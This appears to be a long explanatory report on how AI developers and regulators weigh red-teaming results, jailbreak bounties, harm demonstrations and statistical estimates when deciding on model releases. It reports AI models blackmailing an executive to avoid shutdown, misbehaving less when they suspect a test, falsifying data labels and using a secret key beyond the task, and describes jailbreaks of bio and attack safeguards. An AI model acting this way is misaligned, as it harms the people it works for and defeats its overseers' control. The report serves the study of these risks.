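OpenAI has run its biology bounties on models that customers could already use. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applications in July, when ChatGPT Agent was already available. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) followed in September, a month after that model's release. It offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with one prompt, without setting off moderation.

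OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five for GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). Cyber Security News reports that the bounty covered the model only in Codex Desktop, one of OpenAI's apps. If testers failed to break the model there, that would be weak evidence that it would hold up in a product with different filters.

In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that this bounty would become a permanent private programme covering GPT-5.6 and later models, and doubled the top reward to $50,000. No results from any of these bounties appear to be public, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone had won the top reward or why OpenAI raised it.

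Anthropic also has a permanent programme, the *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), which offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak that gets detailed answers to harmful biological questions. Accepted participants get free access to a copy of Anthropic's latest model with its current filters. Both companies can use what they learn when preparing the next release, but customers already have access to the model that participants are attacking.

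### How the rules affect the result

A company running a public test has to decide who may enter, what counts as success, what to pay for, whether to name the models, who will grade the answers, what participants may publish and what legal protection they have. Each choice can change the result even if the model stays the same.

Open entry brings in people a company wouldn't have thought to invite, but most of them may find nothing. In Gray Swan's November challenge, only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants broke a model even once. Saying that 4,508 people tested a model is therefore more reassuring than it should be. The company could instead report how many testers had broken at least one model, because their failure to break a particular model is better evidence that it is hard to break.

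An open event can also serve as a qualifying round. The organisers of the ARIA exercise chose participants for a later test of office software from its 30 highest scorers. This approach recruits widely and still selects people with proven skill, but skill at extracting spoilers doesn't qualify someone to judge a biological protocol. A company also has good reason to vet everyone who takes part in a biology test, because it has to show them which questions it considers dangerous.

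The definition of success is probably the most important choice. Willison (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, objected to Anthropic's first bounty because it counted only universal jailbreaks. He argued that methods working on only some of the questions would also have revealed worrying gaps.

A small change in the number of questions can greatly change a jailbreak's chance of passing the test. Suppose a jailbreak has an 80% chance of working on any one question, independently of the others, and must work on every question to pass. It will pass a ten-question test 11% of the time, an eight-question test 17% of the time and a five-question test 33% of the time. In all three tests, the company would usually record the jailbreak as a failure even though it gets most of the dangerous answers.

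Counting universal jailbreaks can be justified because somebody planning an attack needs help with many steps, and a method that works on everything is easy to pass on. But Willison's objection is strong when a plan has one hard step, because a jailbreak that helped a novice with only that step would provide most of the uplift and still not win a prize for a universal jailbreak.

In Anthropic's demo, for example, one participant succeeded under the strict definition, and another used a method that was borderline universal. HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that the remaining two used several separate jailbreaks. A person who wanted the eight answers wouldn't care whether they came from one jailbreak or several.

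Some questions also matter much more than others. Willison asked a rival model the demo's first question, about protective equipment for handling a nerve agent, and it answered. A company should therefore publish how many questions the best partial attempts got the model to answer, and have experts identify in advance any question whose answer would be a serious concern on its own.

Prizes affect what people look for. Singapore's organisers gave three points for a biased answer after one prompt, two points after two and one after three, because they wanted short examples for later tests. Participants got 86.1% of their successes with a single prompt. This shows that one prompt is often enough, but the scoring rewarded participants for keeping their conversations short.

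In the 2025 agent challenge, the top five participants all finished with 924 different successes, so Gray Swan ranked them by speed. The five had probably run out of combinations of model and behaviour to break. Gray Swan's scoring encouraged people to cover many combinations, which helps in comparing models, but gave them little reason to look for the most harmful version of any one failure.

A prize for only the first winner can also hide how many attacks exist, because others may stop looking once somebody has claimed it. Anthropic's current programme pays for each new universal jailbreak, which gives people a reason to continue.

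Hiding models' names makes comparisons fairer, because participants can't concentrate on a company they dislike or rely on a model's reputation. It also lets organizers include unreleased models. But the public may never learn which results belong to which product. When Gray Swan published its 2025 ranking, seven models stayed anonymous at the developers' request, and none of them was among the eight hardest to break. The developers may have been protecting unannounced products, but readers can't rule out an attempt to hide poor results.

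The date a model joins the challenge also matters. OpenAI's o3 entered late, after participants had practised on the other models, and the researchers warn that this may have made it look easier to break.

Large events need automated grading, which can pass bad answers and fail good ones. Anthropic used Claude to compare each answer with one from a model without safeguards. Claude refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and 10% of those for the fourth question. Anthropic estimated that regrading would have changed only 0.26% of outcomes, but with four winners, even a few wrong decisions could have changed the main result. So it rechecked the two people who had passed the seventh question and failed the eighth.

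Gray Swan let participants appeal grading decisions to AISI's experts. People appeal when they think a grader has wrongly rejected their work, but rarely when it has wrongly accepted it, so appeals alone tend to raise the count of successful attacks. The researchers later applied a stricter automated judge before choosing attacks for a permanent test set, and some of the 62,000 successes might not have passed it.

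Human graders don't automatically agree either. In the ARIA pilot, annotators recorded a broken rule in 29% of their yes-or-no labels before calibration, compared with 18% of the calibrated labels. The calibrated set was less than half as large and may have covered different conversations, so calibration may not explain the whole gap. After the first day at DEF CON in 2024, the organisers required submissions in English because the judges had trouble grading languages such as Japanese and Korean. The English requirement made grading more reliable but excluded the kind of failure Singapore's participants were finding.

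Disclosure rules determine who else can learn from a test. OpenAI's biology bounties put all prompts, answers and findings under a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic forbids participants to reveal jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them. It is reasonable to keep the methods secret, but both companies could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent, the best partial result and whether fixes held without endangering anyone.

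*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a later public competition whose organisers limited who received which attacks. They gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on open-weight ones, and gave the full data to AISI and CAISI. They published the testing software and a small set of attacks on open-weight models. This lets the British and American governments check the companies' claims without giving the public a list of working attacks.

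Legal protection affects who takes part. An official programme permits participants to attack the model within its rules, but someone who tries the same thing from an ordinary account may lose the account or fear a lawsuit. Kennedy and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues for a "safe harbor", under which companies would promise not to punish researchers who test their models in good faith. Without such a promise, cautious people with jobs to lose are likely to stay away, and a company may first learn of a failure when somebody posts it online.

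### What crowds and experts find

Public participants add variety to testing. In Singapore's tests, they covered languages that few laboratories could cover with their own staff. Another participant thought of asking OLMo for legal advice. Kennedy and colleagues argue that in-house teams tend to use the developer's categories of harm and miss those that users would name. They helped organise the exercises they recommend, but these examples support their argument.

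Crowds are worse at judging whether an answer is dangerous. In Anthropic's early study, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), some paid members of the public produced attacks that took specialist knowledge to evaluate, and the researchers didn't know whether those people had that knowledge. Anthropic's staff also found successful types of attack that were missing from the crowd's data. The DEF CON winner similarly concluded that a company needs lawyers to test whether its model gives legal advice.

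Expert testing also leaves gaps. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes OpenAI's work with outside specialists as very useful but "not a comprehensive evaluation of all possible risks". OpenAI chose the specialists' fields partly based on risks people had already seen in earlier systems, which isn't a good way to discover new ones.

These examples come from different models and tasks, so they can't show how much a crowd adds to a good expert team. In a direct comparison, both groups would have the same model, goals and hours, and graders would mark the results without knowing which group produced them. Such a study may exist, but the closest one that is easy to find comes from Singapore in 2024.

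| | Specialists, in person | Public, online |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 308 |
| Time available | Half a day | Twelve days, whenever they liked |
| Answers flagged | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Flags that graders accepted | 1,335 (60%) | 1,887 (61%) |
| Accepted flags per person | About 25 | About 6 |

The two groups were almost equally good at recognising what the graders would accept as bias. That makes sense, because people don't need a degree to recognise a stereotype about their own region. The specialists found about four times as many examples each, but they had travelled to Singapore to do it, while people online could log in once and leave. The graders didn't record how serious each example was, and experts should have their largest advantage in finding serious ones.

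The result may well be different in biology, where recognising a serious answer takes training. A company could test this fairly cheaply by giving a group of invited jailbreakers and a group of biologists the same older model for the same number of hours. A separate panel could then grade both sets of answers blind, to show which serious failures each group found that the other missed.

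## Weigh a public demonstration of harm

Bounty participants report what they find to the company, but anyone else who gets a harmful answer can post it online. If a mother publishes a genuine video of the AI tutor writing her son's entire essay, the company can no longer claim that its safeguards always hold.

Very little else follows from the video. It may have worked on her first try or her 200th. Her son might have found an equally good essay on a website, in which case the tutor added nothing. His teacher might have spotted it at once.

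The company can find out most of what it needs by asking five questions.

| Question | What can go wrong without an answer |
|---|---|
| Exactly which model and version produced it, with what settings and tools? | The company worries about something the launch version doesn't do |
| How many attempts did people make, and what happened in the others? | A failure that happens once in 200 attempts looks like a habit |
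| Who judged the output? | Fluent nonsense passes for dangerous advice |
| What could the same people have done without the model? | The model gets the blame for something a search engine would have told them |
| Has somebody independent repeated it? | The decision rests on a fluke, a mistake or a fake |

If the demonstrator shares the prompts, staff can rerun them many times on the launch version, often within a day. Comparing the results with what people can do without the model takes much longer, and people who publish demonstrations have little reason to do it.

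### Chatbots and biological weapons

In *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (2023), Soice, Rocha and colleagues gave three groups of non-scientists at MIT an hour to find out whether chatbots could help an untrained person cause a pandemic. The chatbots named four candidate viruses and gave advice on obtaining them. The researchers concluded that such models would make pandemic agents widely accessible, even to people with little or no laboratory training, as soon as scientists had credibly identified them.

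They acknowledged that their method was a classroom exercise without "replicate prompts and detailed records". Participants could use search engines on their own devices, but no group was limited to search engines.

A hackathon later that year did include a comparison. Participants put malicious requests to two versions of Llama 2, a model whose weights Meta had published (Gopal and colleagues, 2023, *Will Releasing the Weights of Future Large Language Models Grant Widespread Access to Pandemic Agents?*). The ordinary version mostly refused. The other, trained not to refuse, gave some participants nearly all the key information they needed to obtain a dangerous virus. This comparison shows how much difference the refusals made, but not whether participants with only the internet would have done worse.

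The research organisation RAND tested that in the summer of 2023 by asking 12 teams of three to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional scenarios (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*). In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two also had an AI model. The teams had seven weeks, and each person could work up to 80 hours. Eight specialists in biology and security then scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless).

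| | Classroom exercise | RAND study |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Several chatbots, including GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 | Two unnamed models |
| Attempts | Three groups, one hour each | 12 main teams and three extra ones |
| Judges | The researchers, using the groups' own reports | Eight specialists, who discussed their scores |
| Comparison without a model | None | Four teams |
| Independent repetition | Difficult without detailed records | Difficult without the models' names |

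Teams with a model scored 3.30 on average, and teams without one scored 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant, and none of the plans was good enough to carry out.

The models in RAND's study also produced troubling answers, which would have made a striking demonstration on their own. But Mouton and colleagues found that these answers generally mirrored information readily available on the internet, and that the control teams, which had only the internet, planned about as well as those with a model. Users' impressions were unreliable too. One team said its model had given it the information it needed, but its plan scored lowest of the 12.

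One of the extra teams, of people skilled at jailbreaking, wrote the highest-scoring plan of all 15. The chat logs and interviews suggested that the team owed its score mainly to careful reading of academic papers. The judges also never formally discussed its plan, a step that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. Someone looking for a demonstration of harm could have stopped at the score and missed both points.

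However, RAND's result doesn't establish that AI doesn't help. With so few teams, the published figures imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the study could have missed an average gain of up to roughly 0.8 points. One of the models refused many detailed questions, so its results partly reflect its safeguards. The main teams were also meant to include somebody with experience in biology, whereas the MIT exercise was about people without any. RAND gave models to two teams with little knowledge of biology or AI, and they did badly, but it had no similar team without a model for comparison.

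RAND also tested only planning. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND may therefore have overstated its publicised conclusion that language models do not increase the risk of such an attack.

RAND itself published a very different view a year later, when Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that models could already guide motivated users in developing biological weapons. They supported this with examples, which leave open what the same users could have done without the models. In a controlled study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with AI models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as novices with only the internet. But these were problems people could solve at a computer, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues found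 no clear benefit.

So RAND's null result is an outdated guide to what models can tell people. The MIT researchers were right to expect that models would make specialist knowledge easier to get, although their exercise couldn't prove it. So far, no published laboratory trial supports their larger claim that untrained people would gain access to pandemic agents.

### Staged blackmail

Demonstrations of propensity need a different comparison, because they don't test whether the model helped a person. The useful test is whether the model still misbehaves when the testers remove the supposed cause.

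Anthropic made this comparison in its best-known staged scenario. Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Misalignment*, put models in charge of email at a fictional company. Each model learned from the emails that an executive planned to shut it down and that he was having an affair. Across 100 runs per model, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him 96% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so 80%. When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and any conflict with the model's assigned goal, the harmful behaviour almost disappeared.

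The study does well on most of the checklist. It named the models, counted the attempts and published the code so that others could repeat it. But the 96% rate only measures how consistently the model behaved across 100 runs of one scenario, in which the researchers had deliberately left it few other options. It doesn't measure how often an office assistant will face a similar situation. Anthropic said it knew of no such behaviour in real use.

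Researchers at AISI criticised this kind of work in *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield and colleagues, 2025). They compared research on AI "scheming" with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water" and "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for it or just signed about two things she could see, and we can't tell which from the anecdote. The researchers argued that studies of scheming also rely too much on anecdotes and contrived situations, often lack control conditions, and describe models in words that assume human motives.

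People who build such scenarios reply that researchers learn what to measure from an existence proof. Anthropic's work supports this. The company reported blackmail by Claude Opus 4 in the model's system card in May 2025, and the study of 16 models, which included a control condition, followed in June. Researchers would have had little reason to run that study without the earlier result.

Both sides have a point, and a release rule can accommodate both. After a staged failure, the company should test the model in many different and more ordinary situations, and set its limit on the failure rate in that test. Dismissing the staged failure because the scene was artificial would be a mistake. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so models can do serious harm outside a fictional company without anyone requesting it. But the break-in wasn't blackmail, and it doesn't make the 96%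 figure a forecast.

Models may also recognise that a scene is staged. When Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, the model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was being tested. The artificial scenario created the opportunity for blackmail, but it may therefore also have made the behaviour look rarer.

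### Vulnerabilities found by Mythos Preview

A developer that publishes a frightening demonstration of its own model is also advertising it. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organisations, had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Companies worried about such flaws have a reason to buy a model that finds them.

The evidence was still good because other people could check it. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) described a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. OpenBSD's developers could confirm the flaw by reading the code, and they fixed it. There is no comparably quick and safe way to check a biological protocol.

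When Anthropic published, more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so most were still secret. For some of them, Anthropic released cryptographic fingerprints of its reports, which will let readers confirm later that it already had those reports in April. Until then, outsiders have to take the total on trust. Professional reviewers had checked 198 reports and agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of cases, which is encouraging for the rest if the 198 were typical.

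Anthropic also reported the number of attempts. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but it was one of about a thousand that together cost just under $20,000. Anthropic pointed out that the lower figure makes sense only in hindsight. A reader who remembers only the $50 will underestimate the cost of such discoveries by a factor of several hundred.

Anthropic tested how often Mythos Preview and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. The security company AISLE made a less flattering comparison in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* (2026). It gave small, cheap models the pieces of code that contained some of the published flaws, and they recognised many of them. But this test skipped a large part of the job, which is finding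 the right few lines among millions. AISLE also had a commercial interest, because it sells a competing way of finding flaws.

It is harder to judge whether a demonstration has been independently repeated. In *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7, an unnamed official says a Mythos model found weaknesses in highly secure government systems during an exercise with US intelligence agencies. Anthropic took part in that exercise. AISI's tests are better evidence, because AISI ran them on its own simulated networks and published failures as well as successes.

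People deciding on a release can therefore treat the published flaws as proof of a serious capability. The flaws don't show how much damage attackers would do with the model, particularly if defenders use it first.

### The covert tests published in November 2026

On 18 November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that its investigators had obtained information from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok that could help somebody carry out an attack. In this demonstration, two of the products gave information about a bombing, and the other two about attacks on the electrical grid. All four had safeguards that took effect at some stage, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account, but the investigators got past them with common techniques. Each test took less than 12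 hours.

GAO withheld its prompts and did not reveal which product generated which plan. Homeland Security News Wire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) lists the models as Claude 4, Grok 4, the GPT-5 series and Gemini 3 Flash, but most of these names cover more than one version. GAO ran the tests in the spring, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra the day before GAO published.

GAO tested each product once. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO assigned the scenarios at random and agreed with Anthropic that it had run too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the products. Four successes out of four are still stronger evidence than four transcripts picked from the internet, because GAO reported the result for every product it had chosen. If each test had only a 40% chance of success, all four would have succeeded less than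 3% of the time.

A successful demonstration of harm could include many refusals. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026) describes a discussion between GAO and one company about more than 300 prompts. By the company's account, a third got harmless answers, a third got refusals, and the model steered the rest towards something less harmful. The investigators only needed to keep going until they had what they wanted, though a company could present these figures as evidence that its safeguards work.

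To judge the plans, GAO's investigators visited sites and consulted specialists, including a bomb squad commander who confirmed that a device would work, as one of GAO's directors told Cybernews for *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). They also found errors, including inaccurate maps, overlooked physical barriers and a date on which the expected event wasn't taking place, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). GAO did not test every instruction, and called the plans "largely viable".

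It is less clear how much of the plans came from the products. According to MeriTalk, the investigators assembled them from the products' answers, outside sources and their own experience. OpenAI complained that the report didn't consistently separate ChatGPT's contributions from the rest. Combining sources was realistic, since a real attacker would do the same, but it means that the specialists' verdict on a plan also covers material the model didn't supply.

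The most serious weakness is that no investigators tried to write the same plans without AI. CBS News' *Senate AI hearings in works after platforms planned U.S. terror attack* (2026) quotes GAO's statement that the details "were not novel" and that many were available online. GAO's argument that its results matter therefore rests mainly on speed, since it says the products completed in hours what could have taken weeks or months. When Anthropic objected, GAO accepted that a controlled comparison would be useful but said that measuring any gain in speed was outside the scope of its work. RAND had found a few years earlier that teams with a model planned no better than teams given the same time without one. The products of 2026 are far more capable, so GAO may well be right about speed.

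Nobody has independently repeated the tests. Anthropic said it could not verify the findings and asked for enough detail to reproduce them, in a letter quoted in Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*. OpenAI reran the requests behind 325 responses on a newer model, GPT-6 Astra, and reported more refusals and safer answers. It said the model refused the requests behind the three earlier responses that OpenAI judged to have broken its policies. Rerunning the requests is the right first step, but it shows only that the old conversations no longer work, because GAO's investigators chose each request after seeing the last answer and a replay can't adapt in that way.

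GAO made no recommendations. Senator Maggie Hassan, who had requested the investigation and will chair the Senate's homeland security committee from January, quickly promised that one of the committee's first hearings would be on AI safety. FedScoop reports that she is considering a requirement for more rigorous testing.

Demonstrations had already made an impression on House lawmakers. An account carried by the House Homeland Security Committee describes a briefing that showed them how people could use AI tools to get information about committing acts of terror. The same account mentions Florida's investigation of OpenAI after a fatal university shooting whose suspect had allegedly discussed his plans with ChatGPT. A real case like that provides evidence about whether harm follows, which no staged test can settle, but investigators still have to determine what the model contributed.

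GAO's results are a good reason to require better tests of safeguards, because investigators posing as ordinary users got past those of four widely used products. The results don't support Hassan's prediction that, unless Congress acts, a major AI-assisted attack is "a question of when — not if." She could ask GAO to repeat the exercise with several teams per scenario, half of them limited to a search engine, and to have specialists score the plans without knowing which teams had used AI.

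## Turn findings into estimates

GAO's four successes in four tests prove that the products could fail, but they don't show whether a model is within the limits in a company's release rule. To compare a finding with a limit, the company has to turn the finding into a range of plausible rates. The arithmetic is short, and most mistakes come from the assumptions behind it, above all the assumption that attempts are independent.

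### When nobody succeeds

Suppose 100 pupils try to get an essay out of the AI tutor and all fail. The success rate among pupils like these could still be 1%, because at that rate all 100 would fail 37% of the time. It is very unlikely to be 10%, because the chance of all 100 failing would then be about 1 in 38,000.

To find a sensible cut-off, call the chance of success on each attempt p and the number of independent attempts n. The chance that every attempt fails is (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

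(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so n × p ≈ 3 and

p ≈ 3/n.

This is the rule of three. After 100 failures, the upper bound is about 3%. If the true rate were higher than that, fewer than 5% of such tests would end without a success. (This doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3%. That probability also depends on what the company had reason to believe before the test.)

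In Anthropic's invited bounty, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more without finding a universal jailbreak. The bound is one universal jailbreak per 1,000 hours (3/3,000), or about 1.6% of participants (3/183). At the per-participant bound, if 1,000 similar people attacked the same safeguards for as long, up to about 16 would succeed. To lower that bound to 1 in 10,000, Anthropic would have needed 30,000 people to try and fail.

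In the open demo that followed, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours in total, and one of them found a universal jailbreak. That is 0.3% of people, well within the bound from the bounty. If each of the bounty's 183 participants had had a 1 in 339 chance of success, there would still have been a 58% chance that all of them failed. The two results are therefore compatible, and the success in the demo is not evidence that Anthropic's safeguards had become weaker. The comparison is loose because the demo had different safeguards, fewer questions and instant grading.

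The hours weren't all equally dangerous either. All four people who passed every question in the demo did so in the last two of its seven days. If each success had been equally likely to come on any day, the chance of this would be under 1%. Anthropic announced the prizes on the third day, which may have drawn in more effort, but even if all the work had been spread evenly over the last five days, the chance would be under 3%. People probably needed several days to learn how the filters behaved, and a bound per hour doesn't account for this because it counts a person's first hour the same as their thirtieth.

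A company can also make a bound look small by counting small units, such as single runs of one task. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulated research task in which Apollo Research checked whether the model falsified data labels. Apollo found no false labels in 20,000 runs where the prompt explained the harm they would do, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015%. Without that explanation, the model falsified labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%, about 11 times the bound. The 20,000 runs were good evidence about one version of one task, but the bound did not hold when the prompt changed.

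### When some attempts succeed

In the 2025 agent challenge, participants succeeded about 62,000 times in 1.8 million attempts, or 3.4% of the time, according to Gray Swan. Somebody who can keep trying needs only one success. If k attempts are independent, they all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.034 and k = 20, (1 − p)^k is 0.966^20, or about 0.50, so the attacker has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. The chance rises to about 97% in 100 attempts.

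Few attackers would get those exact odds, because 3.4% is an average and success rates varied widely. The rate was 1.47% against the most robust model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 6.49% against the least robust, Llama 3.3 70B. The same formula gives a 26% chance of success within 20 attempts against the first model and 74% against the second. Results varied even more between attackers than between models. The ten highest-ranked participants, out of thousands, had at least 8,955 successes between them, about one in seven of the total.

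In Gray Swan's November 2026 challenge, about 2.8% of messages succeeded. If every message had had that chance, someone who sent 100 would have had a 94% chance of succeeding at least once. Yet about three-quarters of participants never succeeded, though participants sent more than 1,200 messages on average. Many of them must have stopped early, but many probably had almost no chance of succeeding. Attackers who succeed can reuse the same trick, so a thousand successes may come from one discovery. For a release decision, it is better to give each attacker a fixed number of attempts and record when each first succeeds.

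A perfect score in a small sample needs similar care. GPT-6.2 Astra solved AISI's Zero Energy simulation in all 12 runs. To find the lowest success rate that is reasonably compatible with this, set the chance of 12 successes in a row to 5%:

p^12 = 0.05, so p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78.

The one-sided 95% lower bound is therefore about 78%. The same calculation for GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes in 11 completed runs gives 76%, so these results can't show which model is more reliable.

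| Independent runs | If all fail, the success rate could be as high as | If all succeed, it could be as low as |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 53% | 47% |
| 12 | 22% | 78% |
| 59 | 5% | 95% |
| 183 | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

(The table uses the exact formula. With only 12 runs, the rule of three would give 25% instead of 22%.) To support a claim that the model succeeds at least 95% of the time, AISI would need 59 successes in a row. At the median of $168 a run, this would cost roughly $10,000, which is not much for a result this important, but it would still provide evidence about only one simulated network.

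### Failures nobody has found

A company can estimate how many weaknesses its testers missed by having two teams work separately and checking how much their findings overlap. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back, and see how many fish in a second catch are marked.

Here is an invented example. One team finds 20 ways to get essays out of the tutor and another finds 15, of which 10 are also on the first team's list. The second team found half of the first team's weaknesses, so it presumably finds about half of everything there is. Its 15 finds are then half of the total:

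20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 25 different weaknesses, so about five remain.

The estimate is too low if the teams share methods. Suppose the tutor has 60 weaknesses, and both teams work from the same public list of tricks, which can expose only 30 of them. The teams could get the results above and conclude that five weaknesses remain, when the true number is 35. Obvious weaknesses cause the same problem, because both teams find them and the overlap grows. If the company instead gives the teams different subjects, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

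The result also depends heavily on a few judgements about what counts as the same weakness. If a reviewer decides that only five of the ten shared finds are the same, the estimate doubles to 60. A company shouldn't put such an estimate in a release rule, but it can use it to decide whether to pay for a third team, preferably one with a different background. The company must also stop the teams from sharing notes until they have all reported.

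### From a small test to a large launch

Some failures are so rare that they appear only when many people use a model. Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast these failures from a small test (*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, 2025).

A model may refuse a request 9,999 times and answer it once. Some researchers call the share of harmful answers the request's elicitation probability. Testers can estimate it by sending the same request many times. They can also use the probabilities the model assigns to each word to calculate how likely it is to give a particular harmful answer. A request can therefore have a measured chance of success even if the model refused it every time in the test.

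The researchers then took the requests with the highest probabilities and turned each probability p into a score, −log(−log p). They found that the top scores rise roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it. Each tenfold increase in requests shrinks −log p for the worst request by a roughly constant factor. In this invented example, it halves each time.

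| Number of requests | Chance that the worst request gets a harmful answer | −log₁₀ of that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million | 8 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 | 1 |

A developer that sent each of 1,000 requests once would almost certainly see no harmful answer. But if the pattern continued, the worst of 100,000 requests would get a harmful answer one time in ten.

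To get the chance of at least one harmful answer across all requests, Jones and colleagues give each request its own probability:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

The average from a small test is a poor substitute for these separate probabilities, because the test may contain none of the requests that can produce harmful answers. Suppose one request in 10,000 produces a harmful answer half the time and the rest never do. A test of 1,000 requests has a 90% chance of including none of the harmful ones, which would give a measured rate of zero. A million requests after launch would still produce about 50 harmful answers.

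The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 requests to forecast the worst of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000. Across all settings, the average error was about fiftyfold on a logarithmic scale, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, while a simpler method that extrapolated from all the requests, not just the worst ones, did so 72% of the time.

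In most of these tests, the researchers measured the chance that the model would produce one specific sentence or keyword. In a smaller and more realistic test, they sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. There, the method correctly predicted in 75% of cases whether the worst request would work more than half the time.

This method can give developers a useful warning, but it assumes that people will send the same kinds of requests after launch as the testers did before it. Real attackers change their approach when something fails. The researchers also never extrapolated beyond a thousandfold increase, and a popular model gets billions of requests.

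### Replaying real conversations

For propensity, a company mostly wants to know how the model will behave with ordinary users. OpenAI forecasts this with a method it calls deployment simulation. It takes recent conversations with an older model, removes the last answer from each and has the new model write a replacement. An automated grader labels any misbehaviour in the new answers, and the share of answers with each label is the forecast. After launch, OpenAI can check the forecast by running the same grader on real conversations. The tutor company could do this with last year's comments on essays.

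Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its own employees had given to Codex, its coding agent. A second AI model imitated the replies from files and online services, because an unreleased model with access to live systems could do real damage. OpenAI rated misbehaviour from 0 to 4, where level 3 means something a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to. In one example, the model was asked to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret key from a running service and used the key to read Slack messages.

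GPT-6 Astra received 34 flags at level 3 or above (0.063% of tasks), 53% fewer than the 73 (0.135%) that GPT-5.6 Sol received. If the flags are treated as independent counts, the 95% range for the reduction is about 30% to 70%, so an improvement is likely but its size is uncertain. However, GPT-6 Astra searched for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model received a level 4 flag, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Such flags could still occur as often as about once in 18,000 tasks, by the rule of three.

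OpenAI cautions that these figures are a better guide to internal use than to customer use. The simulation was also imperfect. A judge asked to pick the real attempt from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart.

The best evidence on how accurate such forecasts are comes from earlier models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a forecast of 10 cases per 100,000 answers typically meant a true figure of about 7 or 15. If the tutor company's limit on unrequested rewriting is 0.5% and its forecast is 0.4%, an error of that size could put the true rate over the limit.

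For forbidden content, Williams and colleagues looked at 13 cases where the rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts did so in 7. Because the sample is small, the simulation's true accuracy could be as low as about 68%, by the same reasoning as for 12 in 12.

The simulation did less well against a very simple forecast for GPT-5.4, which assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would be exactly as common as in the previous model. It beat this forecast in 11 of 20 categories and was no better overall. The rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 11 categories, and the simulation was more accurate in 8 of those. These larger changes matter more, but a company can't know beforehand which categories will have them.

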